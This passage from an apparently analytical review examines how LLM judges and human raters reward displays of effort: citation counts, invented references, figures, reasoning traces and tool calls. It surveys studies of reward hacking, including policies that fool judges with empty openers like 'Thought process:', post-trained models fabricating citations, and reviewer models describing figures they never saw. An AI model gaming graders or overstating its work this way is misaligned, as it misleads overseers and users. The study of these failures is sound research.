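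Access to the sources is a less convincing explanation, because voters on both sites could consult them. Voters on one site may have done so more often than voters on the other, but neither analysis measures that.

The sites also differ in what the number of citations shows about a model's research. SciArena gives both models the same passages from papers, so extra citations don't reflect a wider search. On Search Arena, each system does its own search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its matches with a large search setting and 57.6% with a medium one, and the larger setting also produced more citations. Some of the votes for heavily cited answers may therefore have rewarded real research. But citation count is an imperfect measure of research, since reasoning models on the site cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning and generally performed better. Miroyan and colleagues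 suggest that the reasoning models were filtering out irrelevant pages.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people identical answers with different sources attached. None of these three studies did that with human voters.

### How LLM judges respond to citations

Hou and colleagues also gave the SciArena pairs to four LLM judges, showing each pair in both orders. Unlike the researchers, the judges could not open the cited papers. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

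| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations roughly three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. The judges were prompted to consider "appropriate use of citations", which may explain part of the difference. But a judge given only the answer cannot check whether the cited papers support the claims, so a model could satisfy this preference by citing many papers it had barely used.

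The four judges treated the number of citations differently. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, penalised a high count far more than the researchers did. Llama penalised it slightly, and the other two showed no clear preference. A developer who chose a judge by its overall agreement with people could easily miss this difference.

On the ResearchQA pairs, none of the four judges clearly penalised mismatches between the citations and the reference list, although the human annotators did. Judges can find these errors without access to the sources, just by comparing the numbers in the text with those in the list.

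The contents of the list also affected the judges' preferences. In a further experiment on the same pairs, Hou and colleagues altered the references of one answer and left its text alone. They replaced the publication years with future years, replaced them with wrong past years, or shuffled the words in each title. Each change lowered every judge's preference for the altered answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses among the references, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

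Every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. This suggests that the judges were not simply checking whether the references were valid, since a future year is an obvious error, while a wrong past year looks normal unless the reader knows the paper. The judges may have remembered some of the real dates, or the altered years may have made the sources look old. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges relied on validity.

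### Invented citations

A model can also cite sources that do not exist, and a judge that never looks them up may reward it for doing so. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, investigated when models do this and whether training could be responsible. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

The study uses 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions ask for well-known works, such as much-cited papers or Supreme Court decisions. Another 100 ask for obscure but real works with 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. The last 100 ask for works that do not exist, so any citation in the reply is fabricated.

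The obscure questions were meant to distinguish between two explanations for why models invent sources. If models do so only because they cannot recall real ones, they should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions. Naboulsi predicted that if training instead pushes them towards answers that look well supported, fabrication should rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

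Naboulsi tested three families of open-weight models, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters, at four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The fourth stage is the final release. Everything after the base model counts as post-training.

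Each of these 12 checkpoints (saved versions) answered all the questions under four prompts, without retrieving any documents. The first prompt was neutral and gave no further instruction. The second asked for at least two academic citations. The third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth, the length-matched control, asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs but did not mention sources.

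The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked these against bibliographic and legal databases, then used an LLM judge with web search to re-examine doubtful cases. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented citation.

Asking for citations made post-trained models much more likely to invent them. Their fabrication rate rose from 34.2% with the neutral prompt to 73.7% with the request. In the base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, so the difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points. The pattern held in all three fields.

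The base models rarely cited anything, so their low fabrication rate does not show that they were careful. The base version of OLMo 2, one of the three families, gave a citation in 5% of its answers, while the final version gave one in 76%. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like a post-trained model. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations. With the extra checkpoints included, asking for citations hardly lowered the average rate for base models, but the average for post-trained models still rose by almost as much as before, from 35.2% to 74.9%.

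The length-matched control tests whether a request for citations produces more fabrication simply because it leads to a longer answer. Post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of answers when asked for a long answer and in about 74% when asked for citations, a gap of 28.4 points. The pre-registered checking procedure gave a smaller gap of 12.6 points because it accepted every citation that the databases reported as real. Naboulsi checked 20 such citations by hand, found that the databases were right about only 12, and had 6,852 citations from that group re-examined. The request for citations therefore had an effect beyond length under either procedure, but the measured size of that effect depends heavily on how well the checks worked.

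Part of the effect comes from the number of citations. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being invented, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of counting as fabricated, and an answer with two has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²). In the analysis of 15 checkpoints, the request raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28.

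Across all 12 checkpoints, the prompt that permitted uncertainty reduced the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% with the neutral prompt to 31.9%.

### Whether training rewards the inventions

On the obscure questions, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage of training. With the three extra checkpoints included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. But fabrication also rose steeply on the other questions, and the registered prediction that it would rise more steeply on the obscure ones failed.

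Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by 2.41 on questions about well-known works. The multiplier was 1.09 times as large on obscure questions (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with no difference. This first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered. The larger analysis had an 83% chance, and its estimate of the same ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. The failure to find the registered effect is therefore hard to attribute to a small sample alone.

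Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to see whether an evaluator that never checked sources would favour the post-trained answers. The model used only four features of the citations: their number, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the publications looked. Naboulsi fitted it to answers from two of the families and tested it on pairs from the third. It scored the post-trained answer higher than the base answer in 86% of those pairs.

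The number of citations accounts for most of that preference. When Naboulsi compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to about 52%, with ties counted as half. Naboulsi concludes that the model rewarded the number of citations and that plausible-looking details added almost nothing.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything and there were no details to compare. The model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48 pairs. Those 48 pairs are too few to establish whether appearance matters, but they do not suggest that it is irrelevant.

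The 86% result is also limited evidence about real judges. Half of the answers used to fit the model came from post-trained checkpoints, and Naboulsi mentions no human ratings of them. If the model learned to distinguish the two halves, its preference shows that post-trained answers have recognisable citation patterns, but not that the judges developers use would reward those patterns. Search Arena voters did favour more citations, but Hou and colleagues found no consistent preference of that kind among LLM judges.

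Naboulsi says that the study does not prove that reward causes fabrication. It compares models at successive stages of training but never changes the reward. To establish the cause, an experimenter would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, such as one that counts citations and another that checks whether they exist.

The timing of the increase is also a problem for the reward explanation. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference optimisation, with no further rise in the final release. Most of the increase therefore came before the models learned from preferences. Preference optimisation may have added to it, but the confidence intervals for the two stages overlap widely.

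Instruction-following could explain much of the pattern. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, so if the user asks for two sources and the model remembers none, it may make them up, even if no judge ever rewarded an invented source. The length-matched control cannot rule this out, because it also changes the instruction.

The direction of the main results is more reliable than the exact rates. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, the checking procedure caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged as invented were invented. The study also includes no closed commercial models, so its rates should not be applied to the leading systems or to models that search before answering.

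Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication in the internal activity of one small post-trained model. On new questions, a simple classifier reading that activity ranked an invented citation as more likely to be fake than a real one 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The model's activity therefore differs between invented and real citations, but this does not establish that the model knows which are which.

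### Figures and statistics in scientific papers

LLM reviewers of scientific papers have to judge citations, figures, tables and statistical tests all at once, and they can be badly fooled. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, examined the role of figures more directly. Two open-weight models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper three times with its figures and three times without them, scoring it from 1 to 10.

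Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average score of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clearly accepted papers 6.8. Both models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2 from the text alone. Adding the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the group, and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. Qwen's scores therefore depended more on whether it was shown the figures than on whether human reviewers had accepted the paper.

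Alharbi's audit does not isolate the effect of adding a figure for show. It used the papers' own figures, which may contain useful evidence, and a paper that refers to missing figures is incomplete, so a higher score for the full version could be reasonable. To test whether evaluators reward figures as a sign of effort, a study would have to add an uninformative figure to a complete paper, or replace a relevant figure with an irrelevant one that looks similar.

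Higher scores were not a sign of closer reading. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up in the abstract that contradicted the results table, or a description that did not match its figure. With an ordinary reviewing prompt, Qwen found 11% of the errors from the text alone and 6% when it also had the figures. Pixtral found 18% and 14%, respectively. Neither model reliably found the errors that could be detected only from the images.

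Instructing the models to cross-check the paper raised detection across both from 12.1% to 22.2%. Qwen still found fewer errors with figures (16%) than from text alone (22%), while Pixtral found 25% either way. Figures might have reduced detection by adding more material to process, but the audit does not test that.

Some of the reviews themselves gave a false appearance of effort. The review form had a space for comments on figures, where models were supposed to write "not assessable" if they had received no figures. Half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures anyway. An editor reading one of these reviews would think the reviewer had examined the figures.

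The models did better at spotting some statistical errors. Alharbi added inconsistent p-values, for example by calling a result significant while giving p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Pixtral caught about 67% of these from the text alone and Qwen 28%. When a number in the abstract or introduction contradicted the results, Pixtral caught 36% and Qwen 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

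A reviewer can find the faulty p-value by reading one sentence, but has to compare distant parts of the paper to find the other two errors. An invented result with p = 0.01 would contain no contradiction within the sentence, so the models' success with p = 0.08 is weak evidence that they would question it. The audit also doesn't show whether statistical detail raises a paper's score, because Alharbi did not compare versions of a paper with and without it.

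## Long reasoning and many tool calls

A reasoning trace is easier to check than a citation because the steps are already on the page, but it also looks like work to a reader who doesn't follow them. An AI agent's calls to search engines, code interpreters and other tools look like work too, and a judge that sees the transcript can count them without knowing whether any of them helped.

### Do traces persuade people who cannot check the answer?

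For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

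The study had five groups of 25 participants. The baseline group saw only the answer. The second group also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a short summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards whether or not the answer was right. The fifth saw arguments for and against.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, unlike the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. The group with full traces accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its false trust was 54 / (75 + 54), or 41.9%.

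| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (baseline) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points. The baseline group had the highest false trust. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness, but these figures suggest otherwise.

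Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so two rates have to differ by about 13 or 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Only two differences from the baseline are that large. Participants accepted right answers more often when they saw the full trace and when they saw the one-sided argument. Even these differences are marginal, because each participant made several judgments. The apparent advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance.

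Traces seem to have helped most when participants said they could not solve the problem themselves. In that group, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for those who saw the trace. People may be able to recognise a bad argument for a wrong answer even if they could not have produced a good argument themselves.

Participants gave too much weight to the feeling of having understood. They rated the full trace as helpful in 56.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers. When they did not find the trace helpful, they accepted only 35.6%. The feeling was slightly informative, since the published figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, against about 44% in the second.

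### Missing steps and preferred layouts

A reasoning trace exposes an error only if the reader notices it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 crowd workers one reasoning chain each. Each chain led to a verdict on whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

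When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also said yes for 15.5% of the sound chains, so a missing step raised the rate of yes answers by about 24 points. Because the question prompted them to look for errors, a casual reader would probably find fewer.

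Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models. Models given the same error-spotting task had the same weakness as the people. This is a problem for any judge that relies on traces, because a missing step leaves nothing in the text to notice, unlike two sentences that contradict each other.

Park and colleagues argue that people's trust followed their agreement with the verdict more than the quality of the reasoning. Ratings of trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82), though participants gave them one after the other, which may have pulled them together. Trust was still lower when the reasoning had visible flaws. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 3.23 for sound chains, 2.86 for chains with missing steps, 2.33 for those with contradictions and 2.22 for those with invented details. Confident wording such as "it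 is evident that" cut the odds that participants reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but didn't change their trust. That estimate includes sound chains, so some of the reduction may be fewer false alarms.

The layout of a trace also affects whether people find its errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six formats, using GPT-5's solutions to the same problems. A direct answer gives almost no reasoning, and a plain chain of thought works through the steps in order. The majority-vote format shows one of several chains that reached the same answer. Plan-and-Solve states a plan before carrying it out, Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts fills in a reusable template. Fifty participants looked for errors in solutions to one problem in all six formats, and some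 of the solutions contained a planted mistake.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority-vote chain | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured traces but check simpler ones better. The evidence for the preference is weak, since 13 people preferred Plan-and-Solve and 11 preferred the plain chain. Participants also said they would rely on the plain chain slightly more.

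The difference in locating errors is much larger, 95.5% against 57.1%, and both formats had errors planted in the same problems. It still doesn't show that simplicity helps, because the direct answer is the simplest format and did poorly, while Least-to-Most is heavily structured and did nearly as well as the plain chain. Least-to-Most produced the most false alarms, but each format had at most 50 readers, divided between sound and flawed versions, so its excess over the plain chain may be about three people. The safest conclusion is that a preference vote is a poor guide to which format lets people catch mistakes.

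### Approval for reasoning that never begins

LLM judges can also fail on a much cruder imitation of reasoning. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference solution and awarded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The policy stopped solving problems and shrank its replies to fewer than 30 tokens, but the judge kept awarding points for openers such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them.

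Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten empty replies, including opening phrases, punctuation marks and a single blank space. None of the ten answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. Unlike reference-free judges, these judges were given the correct answer. The table shows the share of empty replies that each of five judges accepted on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

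| Judge | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | A colon | A blank space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3-70B | 86.6% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 24.4% | 35.9% |
| o1 | 37.3% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.4% | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Qwen and Llama accepted a blank space about as often as they accepted the opener. A blank space shows no work, so on these problems their failure has little to do with signs of effort. Claude accepted the blank space more often than the opener.

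GPT-4o and o1, by contrast, both accepted the step-by-step opener more often than the blank on all five sets of questions in the study. On average, GPT-4o accepted the opener 35% of the time and the blank 21% of the time. A preference for words over blanks doesn't explain this, because on the arithmetic problems GPT-4o accepted the Spanish heading "Respuesta" only 1.9% of the time. The promise of reasoning seems to have been enough by itself to make these two judges more likely to accept an answer.

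The blank-space result needs another explanation, which may be that the judge was checking whether the reference answered the question and approving without much regard to the reply. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

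Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one mixed set of questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on the arithmetic questions. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on the arithmetic questions rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Training the judge on examples of the trick worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted each empty reply at most 2.9% of the time on every set of questions, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Training on those alone cut the model's average false-positive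 rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the first sentences lowered it to 0.1%. The added sentences mainly improved the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the opposite exploit, in which a weak judge accepts wrong answers because they are excessively long, and the policy learns to write more of them. Training can produce too much text or almost none, depending on which mistake the judge makes.

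### What a long trace indicates

In one legal reasoning test, GPT-5 used 4,456 tokens on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. A judge that rewarded longer reasoning would have favoured the wrong answers. But these figures don't show that long reasoning causes errors, because hard questions can cause both.

Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then spends 5,000 on each of 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. Its right answers average (90 × 2,000 + 40 × 5,000) / 130, or about 2,900 tokens. Its wrong answers average (10 × 2,000 + 60 × 5,000) / 70, or about 4,600. The gap resembles GPT-5's, even though right and wrong answers within each set are the same length. Without the extra reasoning, the model might have gotten only 20 of the hard questions right.

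Length therefore depends partly on the question, and a judge has to account for that before using length to assess the answer. Comparing two answers to the same question removes that problem, but the longer trace could still come from either a more careful attempt or a confused one. To find out whether extra reasoning helps, an experimenter has to set different reasoning limits on the same questions and check the answers.

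### Calls that a model does not need

Tool calls pose the same difficulty, with the complication that some are plainly unnecessary. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) defines overuse as calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly from its own knowledge, or when the call adds no information. The study tested models that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems.

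Zeng and colleagues first had each model attempt a set of grade-school problems eight times without tools. They called a problem simple if the model got it right at least half the time. With Python available, six leading models averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and 0.58 on the rest, so they barely adjusted their tool use to their need for it. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the others.

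Part of both changes is probably an artefact of the sorting. A model that was lucky on its first eight attempts would tend to do worse on a second round even without tools, and an unlucky one would tend to do better. There were also too few calls to easily explain some of the losses. GLM-4.6 dropped five points on simple problems while making fewer than one call per ten problems, so its calls would have had to cause wrong answers on more than half of the problems where it used tools. There is therefore stronger evidence that models call tools needlessly than that these calls cause wrong answers.

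### Rewarding only the final answer

Tool calls can multiply even when no judge looks at them, so judges who are impressed by activity may not be the cause of excess calls. Zeng and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. During training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8.

The explanation begins with what the reward leaves out. In a simplified version of Zeng and colleagues' theory, calling a tool is worthwhile when

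*P*(right, with tool) − *P*(right, without tool) > λ*C* / *R*,

where *R* is the reward for a right answer, *C* is the extra cost of the call and λ is how much the reward penalises cost. If the reward ignores cost, λ is zero, and a call is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of a right answer by one in ten thousand.

The usual training algorithm also spreads credit too widely. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and every step in an attempt receives credit based on how that attempt's final score compares with the others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr.Credit* that a good final answer can therefore reinforce bad decisions along the way. If attempts that use Python tend to succeed, the useless Python calls in them gain credit along with the useful ones.

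To test whether the lack of a penalty for tool calls was responsible, Zeng and colleagues continued training with one. A right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earned −1. In each group of 32 attempts, the right answer with the fewest calls earned the full 1. Apart from that exception, a model that is right 90% of the time without a tool gains reward by making one call only if the call raises its accuracy above 92.3%.

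Across three sets of problems, the penalty cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 5.1 rounds of calls to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell by more than half and average accuracy did not fall. Most of the calls were therefore unnecessary, even though no judge had rewarded the models for appearing diligent.

The average doesn't show that the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8% on one set of competition problems. A fixed penalty per tool call discourages necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

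### Rewarding tool use for its own sake

Some developers reward tool use directly, because a model that never searches cannot answer questions beyond its knowledge. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, did this while training a judge. It picks the better of two long answers and can first search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. Its reward was

*R* = *V* + *g*λ*T*.

*V* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the judge's score for choosing suitable tools, and λ is the weight on *T*, set at 0.5. The gate *g* is also 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so good tool choices count only when the verdict is right.

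When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, a judge could earn up to half a point for using tools even if it chose the worse answer. It began to search excessively, both during training and afterwards. Doubling the weight on tool use while keeping the gate made no significant difference to accuracy. The excessive searching therefore came from rewarding tool use whether or not the judge chose the better answer, and the size of the reward mattered less.

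A third version rewarded only the verdict, as Zeng and colleagues had rewarded only the final answer, but it had the opposite effect. The judge stopped using tools, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. The starting points may explain the difference, because rewarding only outcomes strengthens whichever habits happen to accompany early success. Zeng and colleagues first trained their models on examples of tool use, and Python reliably helps with arithmetic. Hu and colleagues' judge had to learn to search on its own, and it could be right half the time by guessing between two answers.

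Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a small search agent issued many redundant searches, without becoming more accurate, when its reward measured only overlap with the correct answer. The full reward also included agreement with the retrieved passages and penalties for each call, for repeated queries and for malformed calls. Verma attributes the redundant searches to the lack of a penalty for calls.

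The pattern fits Zeng and colleagues' result and extends it from Python to search. It is weak evidence about the penalty itself, because the run dropped four terms at once, and after about 250 steps Verma paused the run that dropped only the penalty. The account also gives no counts of the extra calls.

Another failure in the same project shows that an agent can get a high training reward without making many calls. When the reward was the sum of all five terms, the training score reached about 0.50 while accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma writes that the agent searched a lot, but the accompanying table shows about one query per question, with about 88% of answers grounded in the retrieved text. The agent had probably learned to produce answers that looked well supported, which raised the reward whether or not they were right.

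Verma's remedy resembles the gate in *OPENREWARD* but opens gradually. With *F* for the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and *A* for the sum of the other terms, the reward becomes

*R* = *F* + *F*σ(*F*)*A*.

The multiplier on *A* is 0 when the answer has nothing in common with the correct one, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 at full overlap. Verma reports that this stopped the agent from gaining reward while getting worse. But a multiplier of 0 also cancels the penalties, so an agent that gets a question completely wrong loses no reward for its calls, whether it made one or twenty. The same is true under Zeng and colleagues' penalty. Neither design gives a model an incentive to stop searching on questions it never solves.

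### Deciding which calls were necessary

Penalising only unnecessary tool calls is an obvious improvement on penalising every call equally, but it requires identifying which calls were unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues found a way to do this for mathematics without a judge. They had models attempt each training problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how often the models could solve it alone. They then trained the models on pairs of attempts at the same problem, marking the attempt with fewer calls as better. One 32-billion-parameter model made 83% fewer calls and gained about 3 points in accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model made 23% fewer calls and gained about 1 point.

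This needs known answers and a great deal of computation. A research report has no single correct answer to count successes against, so the decision about which calls helped falls to another LLM judge. *Dr.Credit* takes this route with credits instead of penalties. Its judge holds the rubric for the report and keeps a list, for each criterion, of the supporting evidence that the agent has already found. When the agent opens a web page, the judge scores how much new support the page adds to each criterion. The credit for turn *t* is

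*c*ₜ = Σₖ *g*ₜ,ₖ,

where *g*ₜ,ₖ is the new support for criterion *k*.

If an agent opens a page with evidence for two criteria and then another page that repeats it, the first visit earns credit on both criteria and the second earns none. The algorithm compares each turn with the average over all attempts at that question, so this credit makes a turn that earns nothing less likely to recur. Ten redundant visits would therefore count against the agent, whereas a scheme that counted calls would reward all ten.

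Searches are harder to credit than visits. A search earns credit if the agent later opens one of its results and finds something new there. It can also earn a little credit for the short excerpts on the results page, which a separate judge scores without checking them against the list of earlier evidence. An agent might earn credit repeatedly by running similar searches that return the same useful excerpts, although Zhu and colleagues do not report that theirs did.

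Across four sets of research tasks, the agent trained this way averaged 61.7 out of 100, compared with 58.2 for the same base model trained only on scores for the finished report. This gain depends on a judge that can distinguish new evidence from old. If the judge counts a rephrased fact as new, the agent earns credit for finding the same thing twice, and training will encourage it to do so again.

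All of these experiments change the reward and count what the model does, but they do not test whether a judge rates an answer higher because more calls preceded it. To test that, an experimenter would have to show judges the same answer and the same useful evidence with two different transcripts. One would contain three calls, and the other would contain those three plus ten that returned nothing new. The ten extra calls would have to be real, so that the result did not depend on whether the judge detects overclaiming.

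## How training against a judge produces displays of effort

When a judge grades a finished model, a bias toward long or well-formatted answers distorts the score but leaves the model unchanged. In training, the effect of that bias builds up over thousands of scored answers, so even a bias too weak to change most verdicts can change how the model writes.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*,

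*J*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *B*(*y*) + ε,

where *r* is the answer's true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. They define reward hacking as training that raises the average of *B* while the average of *r* stays level or falls.

By this definition, a biased score alone is not hacking. If answers become both longer and more accurate, *B* and *r* both rise, and the judge has rewarded a real improvement along with the extra length.

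Noise in a judge's scores does less harm in training than bias. Noise raises some scores and lowers others without favouring any kind of answer, so its effects mostly cancel over thousands of answers. The effects of bias add up because it favours the same feature every time.

### One training step

The usual training algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same prompt, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It turns each answer's score into an advantage,

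*A* = (*J* − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes two good answers with a true quality of 0.6 and two weak ones with a true quality of 0.4. One answer of each kind includes a list of sources, and the judge adds 0.5 to the scores of those two answers whether or not the sources are useful.

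| Answer | True quality | Source list | Judge's score | Advantage | Advantage with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | No | 0.6 | −0.56 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes | 1.1 | +1.30 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | No | 0.4 | −1.30 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.56 | −1.00 |

Training reinforces the weak answer with a source list, which scores above the mean of 0.75, and discourages the good answer without one, which scores below it. This happens whenever the bonus for a list exceeds 0.2, the difference in true quality between the good and weak answers. With a smaller bonus, both good answers score above the mean, but training reinforces the one with the list more, so lists still become more common.

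In this example, the two good answers have an average advantage of +0.37, while the two answers with lists average +0.93. The policy is learning both to write better answers and to add lists, but the pressure to add lists is two and a half times as strong.

Once every answer has a list, the scores are 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 1.0, the advantages are the same as with an unbiased judge, and training again rewards quality. A fixed bonus for one feature therefore stops distorting the comparison when all the answers have it. The feature remains, though, because an answer without it would score lower. Many effort cues also have no natural limit. A model can always add another source or paragraph, and the additions may crowd out something useful.

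The group comparison also cancels any leniency that applies equally to every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) illustrates this with a task in which a model explains a decision by citing the features that determine it. The researchers trained the same policy against several deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker tracked the true score. One weakened checker gave full marks to any answer with the right decision. Every answer had the right decision, so the scores did not differ, and 137 of 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. Its true score fell only from 0.731 to 0.714.

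Another weakened checker rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision. The policy learned to cite too many, in one case eight when only three mattered. Its training score reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

A judge's false-positive rate is a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers at random, its errors mostly add noise. A judge that accepts only 10% may be more dangerous if those answers all share a feature the policy can learn to produce, because the rate will rise as the policy learns it.

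### Planting a bias in a judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe *r* directly or separate one bias from another. Wang and colleagues got around this by building CHERRL, a training environment in which they chose the bias themselves. One LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric in the usual way. A second looks for a single planted feature and returns *b* = 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy trains on

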